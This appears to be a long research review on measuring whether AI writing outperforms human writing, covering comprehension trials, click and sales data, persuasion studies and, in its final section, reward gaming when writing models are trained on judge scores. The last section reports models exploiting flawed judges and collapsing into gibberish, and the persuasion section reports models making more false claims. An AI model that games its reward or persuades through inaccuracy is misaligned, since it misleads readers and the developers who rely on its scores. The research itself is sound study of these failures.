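A tester could check whether praise can also help raters by having a model describe each story's merits and include some false descriptions, such as a pattern of images that isn't there or a clumsy passage presented as subtle. Raters who accept the true descriptions and reject the false ones are learning something about the stories. If they accept both equally often, the descriptions are only persuading them.

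## Measuring what readers understand

When a text is meant to explain something, a tester can quiz readers on the subject instead of asking them which text is better. The readers don't need to know why one version worked better, or even that another version exists.

Comprehension is therefore the best candidate for a verifier of explanatory writing. Someone still has to choose the questions, and experts don't fully agree on which ones are worth asking. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), three medical annotators each picked the four best of ten questions about the same research abstracts. Their choices overlapped by 41%, so two annotators typically shared a little over two of their four questions. Picking at random would give about 1.6. But the annotators chose before anyone took the test, and the same questions were used for every version.

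### How a trial works

The tester first decides what every writer, human or model, must convey, for example ten facts about how a vaccine works and two consequences of those facts. Otherwise a writer could make the job easier by leaving out the hard part.

Someone who hasn't seen any of the versions then writes the questions from that list. A question writer who had seen them might borrow a phrase from one, and that version's readers would recognise the answer. A computer randomly assigns each reader to one version. Another group answers without reading anything, to show how much people already knew.

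The simplest measure of understanding is how many questions readers answer correctly straight after reading, but how long they took to read and how much they remember days later also matter. The ASCO Post describes a trial that recorded reading time for 200 cancer patients, who received either standard scan reports or versions simplified by a language model. Google Research reports that students using Learn Your Way, an AI system that reworks textbook material, scored 11 percentage points higher on retention tests than students using an ordinary digital reader. The system also adds quizzes and audio, so the higher scores can't be attributed to its prose alone.

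The most demanding measure is whether readers can apply an idea to a new problem. *Complexity, Simplification, and Court Approval* describes a planned experiment in which people answer bar exam questions with a plain summary, a summary in legalese, no summary, or a choice between them.

### Google's simplified texts

The largest of these trials comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model rewrite 31 short excerpts in simpler language while keeping all the information. They refined its instructions over 824 rounds, using other models to score the rewrites for readability and for lost or distorted content. Researchers who hadn't seen the rewrites prepared two multiple-choice questions for each excerpt, with five options each.

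The 4,563 participants had no education in the subject they read about. Each saw the original excerpts, the simplified ones or both, and only some could look back at the text while answering. They gave 49,582 answers.

Among those who could look back, readers of the originals got 44.3% right and readers of the simplified texts 48.2%. The gain was 3.9 points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 6.3. Some of those answers were lucky, since a guess is right one time in five. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share who did know it was

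(score − 0.20) / 0.80

which gives about 30% for the originals and 35% for the simplified texts. On a typical question, then, simplification helped about one more reader in twenty. Participants who couldn't look back scored up to 9 points lower with either version, but the gain from simplification stayed at about 4 points.

Biomedical research articles account for much of the overall gain of 3.9 points. Without them, the average gain would be about 2 points. Scores rose by 14.6 points for biomedical articles, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing and 3.5 for law. Scores for the two remaining subjects, biology and literature, must therefore have fallen by about 2 points on average, which could easily be chance.

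The gains also tended to be larger on questions that few readers of the original could answer. The biggest, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease. The original said that "gas exchange is impaired", and the rewrite said that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly".

The biomedical result comes from only five excerpts, which scientists wrote for other scientists. The trial is good evidence that a model can make specialist prose easier for outsiders to understand, but it can't show whether a good science writer would have done better.

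### Models against human explainers

Trials of patient documents often have the same weakness. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 576 people without medical training one of five hospital documents, either as a physician wrote it or as ChatGPT simplified it. Readers of a simplified MRI report got 80.3% of answers right, compared with 53.7% for readers of the original. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) found a median score of 4 out of 5 for a letter rewritten by GPT-4 and 2 for the conventional one. These gains are large, but doctors usually write such documents with other professionals in mind.

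*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared GPT-4 with scientists who were trying to explain their research to non-specialists. The scientists had written short summaries of their papers for the journal *PNAS*, and GPT-4 wrote its own from the papers' abstracts. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's readers got roughly 65% right and the scientists' readers 60%, a difference that chance could explain. Readers also described the research in their own words, and those who had read GPT-4's summaries got clearly better marks. But the markers were two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4 itself, and they may have given higher marks for phrases that readers had picked up from GPT-4. Markowitz had also selected the 20 pairs of summaries in which GPT-4's wording was simplest relative to the scientists'.

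Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 biomedical abstracts with published plain-language summaries written by people, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each under different instructions. The 150 lay readers answered the same three questions whichever version they saw, and were significantly more accurate after reading the human summaries. Another model drafted the questions. If it based them on the human summaries, the result would mean less, because those summaries would be sure to contain the answers. Only about a third of the responses passed the researchers' strict checks on attention and working time, but the comparison included all the responses.

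In the trial by Chan and colleagues, AI did better. Fifty people read three summaries that authors or editors had written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and three that GPT-5.2 had written for them personally. They scored an average of 9.03 with the human summaries and 9.83 with the AI ones; 27 people did better with the AI summaries and 13 did worse. GPT-5.2 may have done better because it is much newer than GPT-4. But before reading each personal summary, people had asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, so they had spent extra time on it and may have learned the answers there. They also always read the human summaries first, and the analysis left out people who dropped out.

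It isn't clear from this evidence whether models or people write better summaries of medical research. The human writers also weren't especially strong competition, since they were scientists and reviewers who were experts in their subjects but not necessarily in explaining them.

### How many answers a trial needs

Suppose 70% of answers are right after the best human explanation, and a tester wants to know whether a model can raise that to 74%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the number of independent answers needed for each version is

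n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.74, this is 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.1924) / 0.0016, or about 2,000.

| Correct after the human text | Correct after the model's text | Independent answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 8,100 |
| 70% | 74% | 2,000 |
| 70% | 78% | 470 |
| 70% | 90% | 60 |

Ten answers from one person aren't independent, because a careful reader tends to get most of them right. Google's trial collected about 8,300 answers per group, nearly eleven per reader, but its margin of error is about the same as for 3,500 independent answers. At the same ratio, the 74% example would need about 4,700 answers from about 430 readers per version.

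Many trials are too small to detect modest differences in understanding reliably. Markowitz's readers gave about 625 answers for each kind of summary, but reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 65% correct takes nearly 1,500 for each. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, 61 people read a machine translation of a booklet about treating myeloma, a blood cancer, and 60 read a professional translation. When asked whether the medicines could cure the disease completely, 39.4% of those who read the machine translation and 48.3% of those who read the professional one answered correctly. Reliably detecting a real gap of that size would take about 480 readers per version. Both groups scored below 50% on this true-or-false question, which is more worrying than the gap between them.

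### Feeling that one has understood

Readers can sincerely believe they have understood when they haven't, so simply asking them is unreliable, though it would be much easier. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines an illusion of understanding as a case in which a reader thinks an explanation is correct and feels sure they have understood the topic, but is wrong about at least one of these. Even a good explanation can produce this illusion.

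In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 people assessed nine summaries that ChatGPT had written for lay readers. At least 89% called each summary clear, but only 63% correctly understood one of them.

Readers' judgments and their measured understanding can also differ when researchers compare versions of a text. In the study by Guo and colleagues, readers rated the human and AI summaries similarly for simplicity and coherence but understood the human ones better. In Google's trial, simplification made readers more confident even in biology and literature, where comprehension scores apparently didn't rise. Ease of reading can sway people's ratings of quality, and it may similarly sway their ratings of their own understanding.

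A person's rating may still reflect a little of what that person understood. Among the responses that passed Guo and colleagues' checks, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4 or 5 percentage points more correct answers. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between ratings and scores, but with only 50 readers they could easily have missed a weak one. Even if individual ratings are slightly informative, average ratings may not show which version teaches better.

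Readability formulas, which mostly measure word and sentence length, are no more reliable. In Guo and colleagues' trial, they scored GPT-4's summaries as easier to read than the human ones, but readers understood the human ones better. In Bert and colleagues' trial, the formula gave the rewritten letter almost the same score as the original, but readers understood far more of the rewritten one. Even so, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, used ratings and readability formulas as its main outcomes.

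### When a good score misleads

The easiest way to simplify a text is to leave things out. In *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026), criminal justice students read either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then answered the same questions. Those who read the summary couldn't answer correctly or fully, because it had lost much of the case's nuance and depth. The loss can also be smaller and harder to notice. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred the AI's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, but it sometimes replaced exact technical terms with vaguer phrases. Omissions don't lower the score if the questions cover only what the simplified text kept, so the question writer should work from the full list of content.

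A model can also add things that aren't true. Chan and colleagues used an automatic check to compare the background explanations that GPT-5.2 added to its summaries with medical literature. The check confirmed 64% of them when the model wrote for a general reader and 51% when it had a profile of the reader. The unconfirmed explanations may still be true, but a reader could believe a false one and still answer every question about the original study correctly. Some questions should therefore test whether readers hold likely false beliefs.

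A writer can also score well by writing to the questions. A writer who knows them can give each answer its own sentence and skip the reasoning that connects the answers. Even a writer who doesn't know them can guess that one will be about the main result. Google's published examples begin "According to the passage", and a reader can answer such a question by finding the right phrase. In an earlier pilot, Guidroz and colleagues saw that long texts could turn the exercise into a search, so they shortened the texts. This tactic is less useful if the questions stay secret until the texts are final and include new problems.

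Finally, a test can be too easy. If readers of the best human explanation get 96% right, readers of an AI explanation can lead by at most 4 points. Chan and colleagues saw many perfect scores after the AI summaries, so the true gain may have been larger than 0.80. Harder questions or less reading time would leave more room to measure a gain.

### More understood per minute

Superhuman writing could mean that readers understand more per minute from the model's text than from the best human explanation of the same content. A comprehension trial could support this claim, which is one version of the outcome reading.

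A fairer trial would give everyone the same reading time, say two, five or ten minutes, and compare the scores at each. A model whose readers lead at every length has clearly explained the content better to those readers. Dividing the gain in score by the minutes spent reading would be a mistake, because a text that explains almost nothing could win. Suppose people get 30% right without reading anything, 80% after ten minutes with the human text and 75% after six minutes with the model's. The human text adds 5 points a minute and the model's adds 7.5, but a single sentence that takes fifteen seconds to read and adds 5 points would score 20 a minute.

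As in the two-panel contest for stories, the tester would need one trial to find the best of several human explanations and another, with new readers, to compare it with the model's. None of the trials described here did this. The newest model whose writing they tested was GPT-5.2, so the models of late 2026 might well do better than these results suggest. The tester should also say whether the model may write a separate text for each reader. If it may, the fair comparison is with a human tutor who can do the same, rather than an author who writes one text for everyone.

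The method doesn't carry over to fiction, because nobody can list what a novel has to convey apart from the words that convey it. Someone who read a good plot summary of *Middlemarch* could probably answer more questions about who marries whom than someone who read the book, and would spend about twenty fewer hours reading. The summary would therefore score higher on understanding per minute. Questions about why Dorothea's marriage fails would be more relevant, but they have no agreed answer key, so marking them would again depend on a rater's opinion. Some fiction also leaves questions open on purpose, so a reader who finishes *The Turn of the Screw* unsure whether the ghosts are real hasn't misunderstood it.

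## Measuring whether readers click, keep reading, pay or change their minds

Researchers can easily record whether people finish or buy a novel, even though no quiz can measure how good it is. They can also count clicks on a headline, donations after an appeal and changes of opinion after an argument. None of these measures requires anyone to judge the writing, so each could test a claim that defines better writing by its outcomes. The measures differ in how soon results are available and in how much they depend on things other than the writing.

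### Clicks

Clicks are the fastest to collect, since a busy website can get thousands in a day. But readers click before they read the linked page, so a click measures only how well a headline or an advertisement attracts them.

The largest public record comes from Upworthy, an American website that repackaged stories to make them more popular. It showed each visitor a random one of several headline and image combinations for an article, and editors then picked one to publish. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 of these experiments in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, covering about 538 million views from 2013 to 2015.

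Wording alone can greatly change how many people click a headline. For an article about Batman, one headline quoted a woman saying that a superhero has a mental illness, and 1.20% of viewers clicked. Another asked why nobody was calling Batman crazy, and only 0.27% clicked.

Most differences are much smaller and need far more views to detect. Suppose 2.0% of viewers click on the best human headline, and a tester wants to know whether a model's headline can reach 2.13%. The formula used earlier for quiz answers gives the number of views needed for each version:

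n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0208) / 0.0013² ≈ 190,000

Detecting a rise in click rate from 2.0% to 2.5% would take about 14,000 views per version, and detecting a rise to 4% would take about 1,100. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that a typical Upworthy version got about 3,100 views and that the average click rate was 1.52%. With that many views, an experiment could reliably detect a headline that beat the average only if its click rate was about 2.5% or more. Some of the tested headlines also appeared at the bottom of a page, where many of the counted viewers would not have seen them.

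Meta has used clicks on Facebook ads to train a writing model. Its advertising tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected past ads that differed only in wording and trained a reward model to give higher scores to the versions with higher click rates. They then trained a model called AdLlama to write text that scored well, and penalized length because AdLlama tended to write too much.

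The researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained only to imitate good ads. Over ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error gives a 95% range of about 1% to 13% for the increase. This range is wide for such a large trial because the researchers randomised advertisers, whose click rates differ for many reasons besides wording.

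The trial compared AdLlama with another model, so it shows that training on reader behaviour can improve a model's ads, but not that the model writes better ads than people. Some of the gain may also have come from advertisers having more ads to test, rather than better-written ones. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Facebook's system more to choose from, and it favours the versions that do best.

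Advertisers ultimately want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are much rarer. If one click in fifty led to a purchase, the headlines in the example above would have purchase rates of 0.04% and 0.0426%. Telling those rates apart would take about 9.6 million views per version.

Clicks also reveal preferences that people can't predict. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which was catchier. People picked the headline with more clicks no more often than chance. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave similar pairs to a small language model, which picked the one with more clicks 53.7% of the time. After training on click records from earlier experiments, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model without that training, scored 72.1%.

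Before training, the small model mistakenly favoured headlines that asked a question, although these got fewer clicks. So a program can learn from readers' behaviour what they respond to, even when people asked for their opinion do no better than guessing. However, the 86.5% applies to the most clearly separated pairs. When the trained model had to pick the most-clicked of all the headlines tested for an article, usually about four, it was right only 46% of the time. Each headline had so few views that sometimes one got the most clicks by chance.

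### Time and money

Testers can learn more about a story from reading time than from clicks, because reading time depends on the text itself. They can measure it within minutes for a short story and within weeks for a novel. But a long reading time can mean that the reader was absorbed, confused or away from the text. The share of readers who finish is easier to interpret if the texts are equally long, although some people finish a bad book because they paid for it.

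Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured readers' willingness to spend time and money in the same experiment. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that AI had. The story broke off partway through, and readers stated the most they would pay out of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to read it.

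The computer then drew a price at random. Readers whose stated maximum was at least that high paid the drawn price and read the ending. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully, because understating their maximum may mean missing an ending they wanted at that price, and overstating it may mean paying more than they think the ending is worth.

Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought AI had written it, but the average amount they would pay differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. The work they offered differed by less than 2%, and reading time by about 2%. Over a third said they would pay more for human writing, but even among these readers, the label made almost no difference to the money they offered.

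The study is too small to establish that readers' prejudice against AI affects only their ratings and not what they will pay. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If the label had affected payment in the same proportion, a 0.28 standard deviation drop in ratings would have lowered offers by about 1.3 cents, which is within the study's margin of error. Readers also made their offers after reading part of the story, by which point they may have wanted the ending regardless of who wrote it. And since everyone read the same AI story, the experiment can't show whether a human would have written a better one.

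It would work well to compare a model's story with a human's by breaking both off at the same length and selling the endings. This would partly measure suspense, since readers will more readily buy the ending of a story that stops with someone hanging from a cliff than the ending of one that stops during a conversation. Selling readers a second story by the same writer after they finish the first would come closer to measuring whether they were satisfied.

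Real sales involve more money but depend on much more than the text. The cover, price, advertising and author's name all influence people before they read a page. The number of competing books also matters. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* describes Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel's finding that monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, to about 300,000. If readers buy about as many books as before, average sales per title must fall by about two-thirds, even if the books are just as good.

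Large sales totals can also come from publishing many books. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Coral Hart used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels in one year, which together reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 each. That total isn't evidence that any of the novels was exceptional. To test whether AI writes better than any human, a series would provide better evidence than a single book, because the share of people who buy the second volume after reading the first depends more on the writing than a single book's sales do.

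### Changing people's minds

Persuasion experiments have produced the best evidence so far that AI can outdo skilled humans at a language task. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, expose them to an argument and ask again. They compare the change with the change in a control group that reads or discusses something else. Researchers can measure the initial change within minutes, but they need months to find out whether it lasts.

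*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports on conversations about political issues between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

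Instead of talking to a model, some participants read a 200-word message it had written, which is closer to ordinary writing. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another, which implies that the messages moved readers by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, made the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The false claims themselves didn't seem to help, because a model that the researchers told to make up information was no more persuasive. More likely, a model trying to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

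That study had no human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each persuader then typed messages to a stranger, who wasn't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

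| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped a little, but the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers estimated the AI's lead over the coached debaters from a separate experiment, so that estimate isn't exactly comparable with the others.

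None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These individual estimates are rough, since each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, but people within each group seemed to differ very little in skill. There could be an exceptional persuader among the salespeople, negotiators and politicians the researchers didn't test.

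The AI's lead depended on how much and how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the measured difference in how much it and the coached debaters moved people was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. With those limits, the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

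These trials therefore show a superhuman effect in live text conversations between strangers, but not that AI writes more persuasive essays. An essayist can spend a month on 2,000 words without keeping a reader waiting. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared material or type while the other person was replying, so the format removed much of what a good writer relies on. The tie at equal length and speed suggests that, sentence for sentence, the AI in these trials was no more persuasive than a well-prepared expert. But the limit changed length and speed together, so we can't separate their effects.

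The AI was also better at persuading people to give small amounts of real money. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

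Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

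Tests of persuasive *writing* have used weaker human competitors. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by people trained in behavioural science, and then with appeals by ordinary Americans with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. Readers could give each charity a share of a ten-cent bonus, and the model's appeals did better. Professional fundraisers didn't take part.

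Results from other comparisons vary widely. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found an AI advantage over crowd workers who were paid extra if they succeeded. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined earlier studies, reports that the models did not outperform people in some of them, and attributes much of the variation to context. The research still lacks a trial in which leading speechwriters and fundraisers get plenty of time, write to the same length as the model and compete with it to influence what readers do next.

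### Bestsellers in parallel worlds

Readers spend their own time and money on books, so a book's popularity is some evidence of how good it is. But readers also choose books because other people have chosen them, which can turn a small early lead into a huge one.

In a simple model of a market, two equally good books start with one sale each, and each new buyer picks one with probability proportional to its sales so far. After many sales, the first book's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. So in one such market out of five, one book ends up with more than 90% of the sales, although neither is better.

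Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how far this happens with real people. They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split into eight groups and also saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each group, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became across the eight groups.

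Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs did well in different groups. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, in which the website listed songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

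"Best" here means most downloaded by the people who couldn't see the counts, not best by a critic's standard. The experiment shows that success can be a poor guide even to what the same public would choose independently. Real markets probably distort choices more, since they add reviews, advertising and prominent shop displays. If an AI novel topped the bestseller list, rerunning the same history might put another book there.

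Popularity is still useful if testers separate the decision to try a book from what readers do after trying it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the music data and found that the download counts listeners saw affected which songs they tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If books work the same way, the share of people who buy after reading a sample chapter would be a better measure than total sales. A bookshop's website could also run the experiment directly by hiding sales figures and reviews, showing a model's book and several human ones in random order, and giving each the same number of visitors.

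### Books that last

The slowest measure is whether people still read a book decades later. By then the advertising has stopped and the author's friends and enemies are dead. Hume relied on this test when he pointed out that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased them in Paris and London. *Moby-Dick* also passes this test, although it sold poorly when it was first published.

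Lasting success may depend on different qualities from immediate success. *‘Evergreen’ songs as an experimental model for studying cultural evolution* predicts that songs which stay popular for decades have measurable properties that equally successful short-term hits lack, even after allowing for marketing and later media exposure. It also predicts similar properties in literature. If researchers found them, testers could look for them in new books without waiting fifty years, but so far this is only a proposal.

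Social influence also affects which books survive for a long time. Schools assign *Macbeth* partly because earlier generations read it. Many good books have probably disappeared because a publisher failed or nobody translated them. Survival is therefore fairly good evidence that a book has something to offer, but disappearance is weak evidence that it doesn't.

AI novels are too new to judge by how long they last. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no novel by a modern chatbot is more than about four years old. By the time one had lasted fifty years, the model that wrote it would have been obsolete for decades. Testers could instead measure how quickly readership declines over two or three years. This would expose books that owed their success to a launch campaign, but *Moby-Dick* would also have failed the test.

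### Whether an effect is a merit

Clicks, continued reading, payments and persuasion can all increase for reasons that have nothing to do with good writing. If two charities send out equally well-written letters, but one invents a statistic and raises twice as much, the dishonest letter is better when measured by donations. Upworthy's editors and their imitators used experiments to develop the style now known as clickbait. According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, it attracted so much attention that Facebook changed its recommendations in 2016 to limit its spread. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, which also uses Upworthy's archive, links clicks to negative wording, though such wording doesn't necessarily make a headline better.

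Readers don't reliably protect themselves from manipulation. In the 2026 persuasion trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, so a tester who measured only the change in opinion couldn't tell an honest argument from a dishonest one.

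Some writing exists to have an effect on readers, which is a reason to measure that effect. A flood warning that nobody obeys has failed, however elegant its sentences, and it would be odd to praise a fundraising letter that raised no money. Hume's view that eloquence exists to persuade supports this. A critic who ignores the effect of such texts leaves out most of what the writer was trying to do.

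This reply works only as far as the reader shares the writer's purpose. People who read a flood warning want to survive, so a warning that makes them leave in time serves them as well as its writer. A voter reading a political leaflet presumably wants to reach a sound opinion, while the party behind it wants a vote. If the leaflet wins that vote with a false claim, it has served the party but not the voter. Whether it is good writing then depends on whose purpose counts, and no experiment can decide that.

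An experiment can show how much of an effect depends on deception. A tester could give the model and the human writers the same list of checked facts and disqualify any text that adds others. After the first measurement, the tester could tell readers about anything misleading in the text and let them withdraw a donation or change their answer again. Suppose a model's letters raise 40 pence per reader and a human's raise 30, but these amounts fall to 22 and 28 pence after the corrections. The model would be more persuasive at first, but the human would have raised more money that readers were still willing to give.

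For fiction, it is much less clear which effect is the purpose. A thriller should keep people turning pages, but a reader may put down a good poem after four lines to think about it. The same story can also do well by one measure and worse by another. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* describes an experiment in which AI stories were as persuasive as human ones but absorbed readers less. Someone promoting a health message could judge the two equal, while someone who wanted a good story would judge the human ones better.

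## Training a model on these measures and detecting when it games them

Developers train writing models on many of the same measures that testers use. A measure can work well as a test but fail as a training target, because a test scores whatever a writer happens to produce, while training searches for texts that score high. A thorough search will find texts that score high only because the measure overrates them. Gaming a measure means raising the score this way without improving the quality it should track.

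The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### A judge that is nearly always right

Suppose a judge gives 99% of a model's drafts exactly the score they deserve, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The other 1% of drafts end with a paragraph explaining how moving the story is. The judge gives them a 10, although they deserve a 2. Over all drafts, the judge's average error is only 0.08 points, so it would look excellent in a test. A developer now has the model write several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score:

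| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the chosen draft | Average score it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten drafts improves the writing a great deal, but choosing from a thousand gives a worse result than taking the first draft. A thousand drafts almost always include some with a closing paragraph about how moving the story is, and those score highly. Training has a similar effect to choosing from a very large number of drafts. The model produces more of whatever scored well, until nearly every story ends with such a paragraph.

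### Rewards from comparisons and constraints

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make gaming harder by replacing the usual reward model with a judge that compares two texts. The judge reads two answers to the same request, writes principles and a critique, and scores each answer from 0 to 10. During training, the writing model produces a group of answers, and a program picks one at random as the reference. An answer that beats the reference earns +1, and any other answer earns −1. Because the reference comes from the model's latest answers, the standard rises as the model improves.

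The researchers also trained the same starting model with an ordinary reward model, and many of its answers turned into unreadable gibberish. It nevertheless scored 8.87 on WritingBench, an automatically scored public benchmark, while the model trained on comparisons scored 8.29. A separate reward model, which the researchers had fitted to human judgments on their own test requests, scored the gibberish-prone model lower, at 2.83 against 3.84. The ordinary reward model had been 7 or 8 percentage points better than the comparing judge at predicting people's choices, so test accuracy didn't show which one was safer to train on.

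Human evaluators compared only a second pair of models, which had learned from example answers before this training. The model trained on comparisons won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times, a lead that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparisons can prevent a collapse, but weak evidence that they otherwise improve the writing.

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a quality score with constraints that a program or model can check, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. In the paper's example, a user requests a slogan of at most 15 words. The reward model gives 9.0 to a slogan that breaks the limit and 8.9 to one that keeps it, so training on quality alone would favour the wrong slogan.

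A fixed penalty might be too small to correct this, so the program calculates a new one for each group of answers. It has to be large enough to put every answer that breaks a constraint below the group's average:

penalty = (n × r + n × g − total score) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of answers, k is the number that break a constraint, r is the highest score among those k, and g is how far below the average their scores must fall. Suppose three answers have a total score of 19, and the only one that breaks a constraint scored 8. With g set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. That answer's score drops to 4 and the average drops to 5, so training makes the answer less likely.

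With one mid-sized model, training on the quality score alone raised the WritingBench result from 6.14 to 7.05, and training on the combined reward raised it to 7.93. Human evaluators preferred the combined version to the quality-only version in 45.5% of 200 comparisons. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches the 45.5% only if every other comparison was a tie counted as half a win. The constraints stop a model from ignoring the request, but a dull story can meet all of them, so literary quality still depends on the reward model.

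### A rubric that grows during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports the pattern in the table above with real stories. The researchers trained a small model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps, and repeated this with other criteria. On average, the stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The paper cites earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which reward scores also rose while true quality fell.

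Their remedy is to add a criterion every 100 steps, making the rubric more demanding before the decline begins. For each request, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair on each criterion in use. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of its comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one gets one eighth.

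With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model beat the untrained one 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained to raise its total score on a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 70.5% of the time. But the untrained model was a weak opponent. The trained model won only 27.9% of the time against a model from the same family that was three and a half times as large.

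Most of the gain seems to come from comparing stories rather than from growing the rubric. When the researchers used comparisons with the whole rubric from the start, the win rate was 69.6%. When they used the growing rubric without comparisons, it was 55.7%, no better than with the fixed rubric. Three random orders of the criteria did at least as well as the main version, so the order seems to matter little. Even a growing rubric leaves out qualities that readers like but nobody has put into words.

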